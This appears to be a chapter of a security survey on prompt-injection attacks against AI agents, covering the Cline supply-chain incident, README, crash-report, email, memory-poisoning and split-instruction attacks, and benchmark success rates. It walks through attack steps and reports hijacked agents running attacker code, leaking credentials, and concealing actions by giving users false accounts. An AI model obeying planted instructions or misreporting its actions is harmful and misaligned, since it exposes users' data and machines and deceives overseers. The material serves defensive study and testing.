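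Like AutoJack, another group of attacks reached programs running on the user's own computer, in this case programs with a web page as their interface. Zenity says it quickly bypassed the blocks on these pages in Chrome and Edge, and that Comet opened them freely. Comet gave the attacker a reverse shell through a local AI tool, and Gemini did the same through a notebook program for running code. Edge's agent corrupted a database. Edge had been among the safer browsers in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, but those tests examined how browsers keep websites apart, which doesn't protect programs on the user's own machine.

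## Coding agents and developers' machines

In Zenity's attacks on local programs, the browser agent had to reach a second program before the attacker could run commands on the user's computer. A coding agent can run commands from the start, because it has to test the software it writes. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) can do this on the developer's machine, and some companies also run such agents on the servers that build their products. In February 2026 someone published a tampered release of Cline, a popular open-source coding agent. The attacker had probably hijacked a separate agent that Cline's developers used to sort bug reports.

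### What the agent can reach and read

Like a desktop agent, a coding agent on a laptop usually has its user's permissions. It can change source code and open the files where developers keep server keys, cloud account passwords and access tokens, which let a program act on someone's behalf. On a build server, the tokens may include those used to publish new versions of the software. Someone who steals a publishing token can send code to every customer who installs the next update.

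The agent also needs some internet access to download packages, the ready-made components that most programs depend on. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* shows how an attacker can exploit that access. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex offered a preset list of permitted sites for common packages, but the list was so broad that a planted instruction could still give Rehberger remote control of the agent's environment.

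Strangers write much of what a coding agent reads:

- Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) on most public GitHub repositories, or a pull request (a proposed change to the code).
- A library's maintainers write its documentation and code comments, and anyone who compromises the library can change them.
- Error-tracking services collect crash reports, which outsiders may be able to fake.
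- A tool's publisher writes its description, which the agent's software puts in the prompt so that the model knows when to use the tool.

### An issue title at Cline

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent, Claude Code, to respond to new issues on their GitHub repository. It ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts when something happens in a repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands without human approval.

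The script pasted each issue's title into Claude's prompt, the mistake Willison had compared to SQL injection in 2022. The security researcher Adnan Khan realised that a title could therefore contain instructions. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a title that looked like an error message, with an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every test on Khan's copy of the repository. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so the attacker's code ran before Claude could inspect it.

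At this point an attacker would have controlled a temporary machine that could read the repository and write on issues, but couldn't change the code. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, confirms Khan's explanation of how the attacker could get from there to the publishing tokens. The route was a cache in which GitHub Actions keeps downloaded packages for later jobs:

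1. The job that sorted issues shared this cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Neither could overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes old entries once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes.
2. The attacker fills the cache with junk until the real entries disappear, then stores altered packages under the same names.
3. The nightly job loads the altered packages, and the attacker's code runs with access to the publishing tokens.
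4. The attacker uses those tokens to publish an ordinary release. This works because the two stores for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and npm, the registry for its command-line tool, ties it to the package. Neither kind of token distinguishes test versions from ordinary ones.

GitHub had made the second step much easier in November 2025, when it began removing excess cache entries more often than once a day. Cline had sensibly restricted the agent's access to the repository, but those restrictions didn't cover the cache.

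### How someone else found the flaw

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable scripts within 30 minutes.

By then, someone else had probably used the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January with a title copied from Khan's tests, and closed it about five minutes later. Bargury thinks the attacker found the method in the public repository where Khan had run his tests. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed several times in a way that suggested to Khan that someone had tampered with the cache.

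Cline replaced its tokens after Khan's disclosure, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced everything. Cline had relied on an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

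SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. Khan called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but wasn't certain. Bargury is more confident, and the copied title, the failed jobs and the anonymous email all fit his account. If he is right, the attacker used prompt injection only for the first step, running code on one of Cline's build machines. The rest was a conventional attack on a build system, and Cline could have stopped it even after the theft by deleting the right token.

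### What users received

The tampered release differed from the previous one only in its package settings, according to Cline's advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces. The attacker had added a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can do tasks such as handling its user's email. The release was available for about eight hours.

Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads. He works for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks and flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared because it hadn't come from Cline's usual automated pipeline. The number of affected computers could be quite different, because build systems may download the same package many times and a download doesn't always lead to an installation. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer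 Systems* quotes Microsoft as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

Rizwan says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and poses no security risk. But Likhith points out that it is designed to run in the background with access to the command line and the whole disk, and that removing Cline doesn't remove it. He also mentions a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script was set to install the latest version, which should already have had the fix.

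Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point, partly because the same account had probed a test repository at another company, New Relic, a day earlier. He still objects to Cline's rating of the incident as low severity, and he seems right, because the added script could just as easily have installed malware.

The attack could also have reached many more people. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and Khan warned that many of them would update the editor extension automatically. The tokens for the extension stores were exposed to the same attack until Cline replaced them on 9 February. Rizwan reports that an audit found no unauthorised release of the extension.

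Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing tokens, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific build. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in such a setting is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### A refused command and an accepted package

Nvidia researchers showed at the Black Hat conference in August 2025 that an agent can refuse a suspicious command and still run the same code when it arrives in a package. Nvidia's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes two attacks on developers of a fictional data-analysis library, both meant to open a reverse shell on the developer's Windows computer.

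The first used a GitHub issue that claimed part of the library was broken and gave a command to reproduce the error. The command downloaded and ran the attacker's program. Anthropic's demonstration computer-use agent read the issue from a screenshot and ran the command. Cursor read the same issue as text, warned the user about the risk and refused to run the command.

For the second attack, the researchers put the download inside the installation script of a fake package and opened a pull request that added the package to the library's dependencies. When the user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it fetched the proposed changes and, to test them, installed the dependencies. The installation script ran and gave the researchers a reverse shell.

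Cursor's auto-run feature was on, so it ran commands without requiring approval. The second attack also barely needed prompt injection. The malicious command was in the package, so a developer who tested the pull request the same way would have run it too. But a person might have wondered why a stranger wanted to add an unknown package, while Cursor's system prompt encouraged it to read pull requests as useful information about the code.

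Nvidia doesn't report a response from Cursor, but lists controls that Cursor offers. Companies can turn off auto-run, limit it to approved commands, or run agents in containers on Cursor's servers. A list of approved commands would have stopped this attack only if it left out the package installer, which developers use all the time.

### A security review that runs malware

On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed that asking an agent to check unfamiliar code before use can itself infect a developer's computer. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked an agent to test its security.

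The researchers tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Claude Code ran in auto-mode and Codex in auto-review. In these optional modes, a classifier approves commands that it judges safe, and the user sees only the ones it judges risky. Anthropic and OpenAI present the modes as safer than letting the agent act without any checks. In Codex, auto-review can also approve requests for access beyond the sandbox.

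The researchers added a note to the library's README, the file that introduces a project, recommending a security script. The script appeared to run several well-known checking tools but also started a compiled program containing the attack. Compiled programs are hard for people to read, and Claude often inspected them before running them. The researchers therefore placed harmless source code with a matching name beside the program and copied some of the code's text into it, so that the two would seem to belong together. The agents read the note, examined the files, decided they were safe and ran the script without asking the user.

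Milanov and Khlaaf had designed the attack for Claude Code, but it worked on Codex without changes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the newer models sometimes detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, both failed to find any.

The maintainer of another library had tried a blunter attack, adding an instruction that told agents to delete code, but Claude Code detected it. Other attacks had used configuration files, which Claude Code loads only after asking the user to trust the folder. In May 2026 the security company Adversa used such files in TrustFall, an attack in which a single click led Claude Code, Cursor and two other agents to run an attacker's code. A README doesn't trigger the trust question because it is an ordinary text file that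 nearly every project has.

AI Now concludes that developers can't fix this weakness in the model itself, and advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can run code. It considers human approval insufficient because people who see many requests stop reading them carefully. The test shows that the two approval modes can fail, but without a success rate, we can't tell how often they would. It also can't show that every future model will fail. The attack stopped once the program had run, and Milanov and Khlaaf didn't try to break out of a sandbox.

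The Hacker News says that the researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI, but that the work falls outside both companies' formal disclosure programmes. It quotes no reply from either company and reports no known use of the attack outside the laboratory.

### False crash reports

AI Now's attack works only if the developer chooses a library that the attacker has altered. In June 2026, Tenet Security, which specialises in protecting agents, described a method it called agentjacking, which sends text directly to a developer's agent.

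The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from websites and apps. A website that uses Sentry contains a public key, which lets visitors' browsers submit reports but not read them. Anyone can copy the key and submit a false report. Muncaster (2026) writes in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet formatted the text of its false reports to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error.

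The developer then asks a coding agent to fix unresolved Sentry errors. The agent fetches the reports through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It finds a command that looks like a recommended fix and runs it with the developer's permissions. In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded a package that Tenet controlled.

Tenet reports an 85 per cent success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry keys. These organisations would accept a false report, but many of them may not have connected a coding agent to Sentry. Muncaster doesn't say how many attempts the 85 per cent covers or which approval settings the agents used. An agent that asked before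 every command would have given the developer a chance to refuse.

Some agents ran the command even when Tenet had told them to ignore untrusted data. This is understandable, because the text came through a tool that the developer had chosen to connect, and an agent needs the technical information in crash reports to fix the errors.

Sentry seems to have left the problem to its customers and agent makers. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agentjacking Exploits Sentry Logs to Hijack Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* says Sentry declined to change its platform. The same article calls agentjacking an active exploit campaign, while Muncaster and Hackread describe tests by Tenet's researchers.

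### Which text is most dangerous?

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that could help developers decide what to restrict an agent from reading, by showing whether issues, documentation or error messages carry the greatest risk. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and 56 attacks, including ones that steal keys or install malicious packages. The researchers planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, command output and archives. Software recorded which of 12 kinds of input the agent was reading at each step, including logs, error messages and information about the repository.

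Attacks on 19 models without added defences succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average when a language model judged the outcomes, and 15.4 per cent under automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as a changed password or a stolen file. The paper breaks the results down by model, task and type of harm, but not by the origin of the text. Its published logs include the origin labels, so other researchers could make that comparison.

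Attacks succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time when the agent was writing technical documentation and 49.9 per cent when it was organising files, but only 4.6 per cent when it was processing images. Nguyen and colleagues found that five tasks with high rates all told the agent to read material in its environment before acting. This reading may explain the high rates, but they had no comparison group of safer tasks, so they couldn't prove it. One security task had a rate of 49.1 per cent, which suggests, as AI Now's test does, that agents aren't reliably more careful when the work concerns security.

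Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as necessary preparation and carried them out along with the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of the attacked runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2 per cent, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, and according to the paper the low rate shouldn't be read as resistance.

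The judging model probably missed some successful attacks. In a sample that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the human labellers thought the agent had complied. The sample was chosen to include many disputed cases, so the judge may do better on ordinary ones.

All these results come from a simple test agent that issues one shell command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded against this agent in two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, using the same models, and 102 (22.4 per cent) worked again. The software around a model therefore makes a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. The 22.4 per cent is not a success rate for either product, because the researchers didn't repeat the attacks that had failed the first time.

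A simple warning also helped more than Tenet's account might suggest. On selected tasks where attacks worked especially well, the researchers told models to follow only the user's original instruction, and repeated this warning after every command. The attacks' success rate fell from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. These attacks were fixed, though, and adaptive ones might succeed more often.

### Poisoned tools and skills

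An attacker can also publish an MCP server or a skill and wait for developers to install it. MCP servers provide tools that an agent can call, and skills are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or in other text that the agent reads when using the tool. The tool's code can be harmless, in which case a scanner that looks only for malware will miss the hidden instructions.

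Ox Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They included MCP servers, skills, and packages from npm and its Python equivalent, PyPI. Infosecurity Magazine reports how often two kinds of problem appeared among the servers and skills that Ox flagged as suspicious:

| Problem | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
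| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or loading | 16% | 0% |

Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44 per cent of cases, which apparently means flagged skills. This is more than the share with prompt injection or tool poisoning, so Ox must have counted some of these instructions separately. Some may be legitimate, since a skill that posts reports to a company's chat service has to send data out.

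These percentages describe only the flagged components, and the magazine doesn't say how many there were. They therefore don't show how many tools are dangerous, or that about a quarter of all skills contain prompt injection. Ox also has a commercial interest in finding threats that ordinary scanners miss.

Checking a tool before installing it may not be enough. Ox found that 67 per cent of MCP servers, probably of those it flagged, ran on computers controlled by their publishers, where customers can't verify the code. A publisher could change such a tool's description after a developer had reviewed it, and the agent would read the new text the next time it connected.

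## Encoded instructions in email

A developer can inspect a tool before connecting it to an agent, but an inbox is harder to control because anyone who knows the address can send text to it at any time. In 2026 the security company Salt Labs tested how Manus, a general-purpose agent, handled hostile email when connected to a user's Gmail account. Manus spotted ordinary planted instructions and warned the user. But when Salt Labs sent a small program in an unusual encoding, Manus ran the program while trying to read it and warned the user only afterwards.

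### Reading by running

Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden prompt, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The AI agent Manus told the user that the email was malicious, but the researchers concluded that the agent had already started to follow the instructions and stopped only because a security mechanism flagged the action as dangerous. They wondered what would happen if the mechanism failed to detect the danger.

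The researchers tried several disguises, including Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. A rarely used way of writing JavaScript finally worked. It uses only a few different characters and looks like meaningless punctuation. The researchers put a harmless statement in this form into an email. Manus was apparently only trying to decode and display the text, but the statement ran.

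Software can decode Base64 with a fixed table, and a filter can check the resulting text before anything acts on it. Text in the second form is already a working program, and the easiest way to find out what it does is to run it. Manus therefore ran the text before judging whether it was safe, and raised the alarm only after the attack had finished. It could have avoided this by leaving the text undecoded and telling the user that part of the email was unreadable, which is an acceptable answer to a request for a summary.

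The code ran on a server, inside the environment where Manus works, not on the user's computer. Salt Labs ran only a basic statement, so the test shows that an email could cause code to run there, but not which files or accounts the code could have reached. An earlier attack suggests that access to this environment could be useful to an attacker. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how planted text led Manus to open the code editor on its machine to the internet and give the attacker the address and password. Manus had a tool for making such services public and could use it without approval.

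Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it has been fixed, but TechRadar doesn't describe the fix. If Manus now rejects only this encoding, another format that has to be run might still work. A rule against running anything that arrives by email would block all such formats.

### Three uses of encoding

The ciphers and character substitution that testers used against Anthropic's classifiers only hid a request's meaning, and decoding them did no harm. Manus, however, ran the attacker's program by decoding the email, and a filter that decoded it the same way would have run the program too.

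An attack on the chatbot Grok falls between the two. *Zero-click Grok data theft*, by the security company Adversa AI, describes a web page with instructions encrypted in AES, a standard cipher, so a filter can't read them without the key. The page gets the model to decrypt them in its code execution environment. Decryption is harmless, but the model then treats the resulting text as its own. Adversa says that a user who only asked Grok to summarise the page could have their chat history stolen, and that it also demonstrated the technique on Gemini.

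Attackers can also encode the data they steal. In the ShadowLeak attack, the security company Radware hid instructions in an email with white text or tiny fonts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions* reports that Deep Research copied personal data from another email, encoded it in Base64 and sent it to the attacker's web address. Software that checks outgoing traffic for names or addresses would have found the encoded data harder to recognise.

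### Instructions in pieces

Checking each email separately can also miss an instruction that an attacker has split across several emails. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents would put a split instruction back together.

The attack splits a command into two pieces, such as an action and its recipient, and surrounds them with thousands of tokens of harmless filler. A separate cue tells the agent to combine the pieces without mentioning the action, the data or the recipient. To improve the attack, software runs the agent, one model scores how far the attack got, and another uses that feedback to rewrite the pieces and the cue. Each search could take up to 129 runs.

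Lee and colleagues tested seven models with email, GitHub and Slack. Each model faced 81 combinations of a harmless task and an attacker's goal of stealing data, deleting it or damaging someone's reputation. For comparison, they ran the same kind of search on undivided instructions without filler. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The attacks with divided instructions used 8,000 tokens of filler.

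| Model | Complete instruction | Pieces in one place | Pieces in separate tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

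The last column comes closest to instructions scattered across several sources. Some agents clearly can reassemble them, but this version gave the agents more help by repeating each piece three times and opening with a note that encouraged them to remember related information. Separating the pieces also affected models very differently, cutting success from 71.6 to 3.7 per cent on Qwen but raising it on Ministral.

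Most of the attack's strength came from the search, as unrefined divided instructions worked only 5.1 per cent of the time. The filler also mattered: on the four models where dividing the instruction had helped most, the pieces worked 75.3 per cent of the time with filler and never without it. Perhaps without filler, the pieces look too much like the command they form.

The pieces weren't always harmless on their own. When Lee and colleagues removed one piece from attacks that had worked, the cue and the remaining piece still succeeded up to 29.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model and setting. A filter that read each piece separately could therefore have found something harmful in some cases.

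An attack counted as successful if the search found any version that worked, so these rates measure what a persistent attacker can eventually achieve, not the chance that a single email succeeds. The attacker could watch the agent's tool calls during the search, which is realistic only if they can run a close copy of the victim's agent. GPT-5.6-Luna was much more resistant than the others, with an attack success rate of at most 14.8 per cent at any length of filler.

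### OpenClaw and the choice of model

Manus's developer chose its model and security mechanism. OpenClaw, the assistant that the tampered release of Cline installed, leaves far more to the user. It spread in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. Users can choose almost any model that can call tools, and they connect OpenClaw to services such as Google Drive and WhatsApp. During setup, they see a warning that the software is experimental and potentially dangerous.

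In *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (Android Authority, 3 February 2026), the journalist Robert Triggs describes a test he ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. He installed OpenClaw on it with fake files and a throwaway Gmail account. The assistant used an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, small enough to run on his old gaming PC. Every five minutes, a scheduled job prompted the assistant to summarise an unread email.

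Triggs then emailed the assistant from an unfamiliar address and asked for bank details. The assistant searched the documents folder, chose a fake bank statement and sent it back as an attachment, although he hadn't told it which file to choose or how to reply. He also got it to delete the whole folder, supposedly to hide a birthday surprise, and to download and run a script.

The conditions favoured the attack because Triggs controlled both sides, used a small model and had no person approving the assistant's actions. Other cheap models gave mixed results. GPT-4o mini complied as readily as Qwen3. GPT-5 nano read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before going further. Two small Gemini models looked for the documents but wouldn't delete files or run scripts without confirmation.

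Those requests for confirmation worked partly because each email started a separate session, so the attacker couldn't answer them. Triggs points out that if the assistant had been replying on a messaging service, an attacker might have been able to give the confirmation instead of the user.

A much larger test had the opposite result. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email Irarrázaval's OpenClaw assistant and make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got the file. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 and had a few lines of rules against following instructions in email. IronCore Labs' *Prompt Laundering* also reports failed attempts to attack an AI agent directly by email.

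Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply, because replies cost too much, so the attackers learned little from their failures. After about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory that it was probably facing a security exercise. At first it read emails in batches, and an obvious attack made it suspicious of the rest of the batch. Irarrázaval later changed this setup. Xiong and colleagues' adaptive attack, which used feedback from failed attempts, worked about half the time against the same model on desktop tasks.

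A newer commercial model doesn't guarantee safety either. Varonis, a security company, tried ordinary phishing techniques on an OpenClaw email agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Bansal reports in *AI Email Agent Susceptible to Classic Phishing Tactics* that the agent sent cloud credentials, database passwords and customer records to outside addresses. Warning the agent about phishing in its configuration didn't fully prevent the leaks.

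Some of the weaknesses were in the software around the model. Imperva, another security company, found that OpenClaw passed message objects to the model without marking them as untrusted, so attackers could put instructions in a shared contact or a location pin. According to Bansal's *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration*, OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 fixed this.

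A flaw in AgenticMail, which gives agents their own email addresses, allowed a more direct attack. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-57495*, any stranger could email a certain inbox and restart the owner's Claude Code session with permission checks turned off. The software also pasted the email's sender, subject and preview into the prompt. The developers had made another part of the program check that the sender was the owner, but had not applied that check here.

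### Instructions saved in memory

The note that Irarrázaval's assistant saved probably made it more cautious with later emails. An attacker can use the same feature to plant a false fact or an instruction, which is called memory poisoning. An ordinary prompt injection usually stops having an effect when the conversation ends. A poisoned memory can affect a conversation weeks later in which the attacker plays no part, as David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*

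By then the original email may be gone from the prompt, leaving only a memory that the assistant apparently saved on its own. Kasabji therefore recommends storing the source and date of each memory and letting unverified ones expire. He adds that testing an assistant in a single session shows little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory. So far, most demonstrations of memory poisoning have come from researchers.

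*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of persistence. A malicious email that stays in the inbox acts again only when a search retrieves it, so the attacker has to write something that will match the user's future requests. A malicious saved memory, like those ChatGPT keeps, is more dangerous because the software adds it to every later conversation. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes the second kind of attack on ChatGPT users who had connected Google Drive. The attacker needed only the victim's email address to control the current conversation and all future ones. The injection no longer works.

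A saved instruction can also become a command and control channel if it tells the agent to keep fetching text from a place the attacker can edit. In October 2024, the ChatGPT ZombAI attack planted a memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly check GitHub issues for new orders. The attacker could change the orders without reaching the victim again. AgentForger used email in the same way, but Zenity Labs put the orders in the new agent's instructions and schedule, so clearing ChatGPT's memory wouldn't have removed them.

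### The seven stages of promptware

Brodt and colleagues argue that such attacks now resemble malware more than SQL injection, and call them "promptware". Their seven-stage scheme is based on the "kill chain" that security teams use to describe an intrusion, and they apply it to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many of the cases they list include each stage.

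| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's prompt | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions forbid | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for files, tools and ways to continue | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions outlast a single response | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | 2 |
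| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker steals data, runs code or reaches another goal | 36 |

The evidence is strong for the first two stages and the last, and weakest for reconnaissance and for command and control. The only reconnaissance case is an August 2024 study in which the prompt made an application's model examine what it could access and decide what to attack. Most attackers skip this stage because they write the prompt for a product they already know. The second command-and-control case, Reprompt, made Microsoft Copilot keep fetching new prompts from the attacker's server, but only for one session.

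The Morris II worm of March 2024 is an example of lateral movement through email. It sent an email that led an AI assistant to copy the malicious instructions into its outgoing messages, and any assistant that read one of those messages could do the same. The original email stayed in the victim's mail database, where later searches could retrieve it.

The number of stages per attack rose over time, though none of the 36 attacks had more than five. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since. That makes 22 in all, although the count is given as 21 in the paper's abstract and 15 in its introduction. Brodt and colleagues take the rise as evidence that attacks are evolving. It could also reflect what researchers chose to build, since the sample consists of prominent cases and most are demonstrations. The list includes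 Rehberger's work on Claude's computer-use agent twice, with three stages in 2024 and four in 2025, though both entries start with a web page and end with the attacker running code.

The number of stages isn't a good measure of harm either. The 2024 entry has only three stages because Rehberger's program, not the prompt, maintained the connection to his server. He still got full use of the machine, and security teams would have had to look for ordinary malware to find him.

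## How often attacks succeed in controlled tests

A demonstration like Rehberger's needs to work only once. Testers measure how often attacks succeed by running many of them on an agent under fixed conditions. In January 2025 CAISI published an early experiment of this kind on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks raised the success rate from 11 to 81 per cent against the same model.

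### User tasks and injection tasks

CAISI used AgentDojo, a free test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings: a bank, a travel booking service, the chat service Slack, and an office suite with email, calendar and cloud storage. *AgentDojo* (2024) defines two kinds of task. A user task is what the user asks the agent to do, such as adding an event to a calendar. An injection task is what the attacker wants it to do, such as sending out the user's credit card details. The tester puts the attacker's instructions where an outsider's text would appear, such as the body of an email. Pairing the user tasks with the injection tasks in each setting gives more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

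After each AgentDojo run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money, so no language model has to judge the result. AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task then, its failure to do it for an attacker isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version did. The strongest of these attacks worked 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using a random sample of the office tasks, and tried them on the office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the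 victim's software.

The 11 per cent figure mostly measured how well the model resisted attacks that were already public. Xiong and colleagues found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on much newer desktop agents.

### What 25 attempts add

A model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. AgentDojo normally counts a single attempt. CAISI tried each attack 25 times on five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's files for ransom. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

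This is a smaller rise than one might expect. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If every case had *p* = 0.57, the chance of all *k* = 25 attempts failing would be about one in 1.5 billion, and the average success rate would have been almost exactly 100 per cent. The chance of success must therefore have varied widely between cases. For example, if the attacks worked 71 per cent of the time in four-fifths of the cases and never in the rest, the average would be 57 per cent after one attempt and 80 per cent after 25, as CAISI found. Other mixtures would also fit, but all of them must include some cases in which the attack almost never works, because even a 10 per cent chance per attempt grows to 93 per cent over 25 attempts.

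CAISI's results for the separate tasks agree with this. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but the rate was high for getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, which was one of the most damaging attacks and one of the most reliable. The rate was low for the ransom attack, probably because it has so many steps: the agent has to email the contents of five files, delete the files, delete the sent message and write a ransom note to the user.

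Repetition matters most when each attempt has a small but nonzero chance of success. An attacker who can send 25 emails for free will usually do so. If each email has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 22 per cent, and if each has a 5 per cent chance, it is 72 per cent.

### A competition that required concealment

CAISI's testers were a small team working on one model. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 per cent of attempts, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Gray Swan published the results in March 2026, after analysing them with CAISI, UK AISI and several AI companies.

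Each attack was a piece of text planted in something the agent would read, such as a product review or a comment in a code file. It had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, such as running a certain command. A language model then read the agent's reply to the user and rejected the attack if the reply revealed it. Some scenarios also required the agent to give a false explanation. In one, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, but the hijacked assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user it posted the five-star review.

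The second check makes sense because many users see only the final reply, and they can respond to an attack if they notice it. But the published rates therefore leave out attacks that did harm without being concealed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest published rate, 8.5 per cent, but it carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5 per cent, but it carried out the action in about 2 per cent of attempts and concealed it in about a quarter of those. Telling users about an attack does little to help once their files have been sent to a stranger, so for many purposes the rate of harmful actions is the relevant one.

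Attacks succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time against agents that call tools such as email or calendars, 3.1 per cent against computer-use agents and 2.5 per cent against coding agents. Some models, however, were more vulnerable when operating a computer than when calling tools. The rates were 16.2 and 8.9 per cent respectively for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1.1 and 0.6 per cent for Opus 4.5.

The low figure for coding doesn't show that coding agents are safer to use. Gray Swan built the coding scenarios from records of real sessions, while language models simulated parts of the other scenarios. The organisers suspect that the real records looked more like the material developers use to train their models to resist attacks. A hijacked coding agent can also do more harm than most other hijacked agents, as the attack on Cline showed.

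The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan had also asked the AI companies to turn off any filters around the models, and most models ran without extended reasoning. The organisers therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted text. But a skilled attacker could probably exceed these rates by reusing the attacks that work, because each rate is an average over all attempts, including the clumsy ones.

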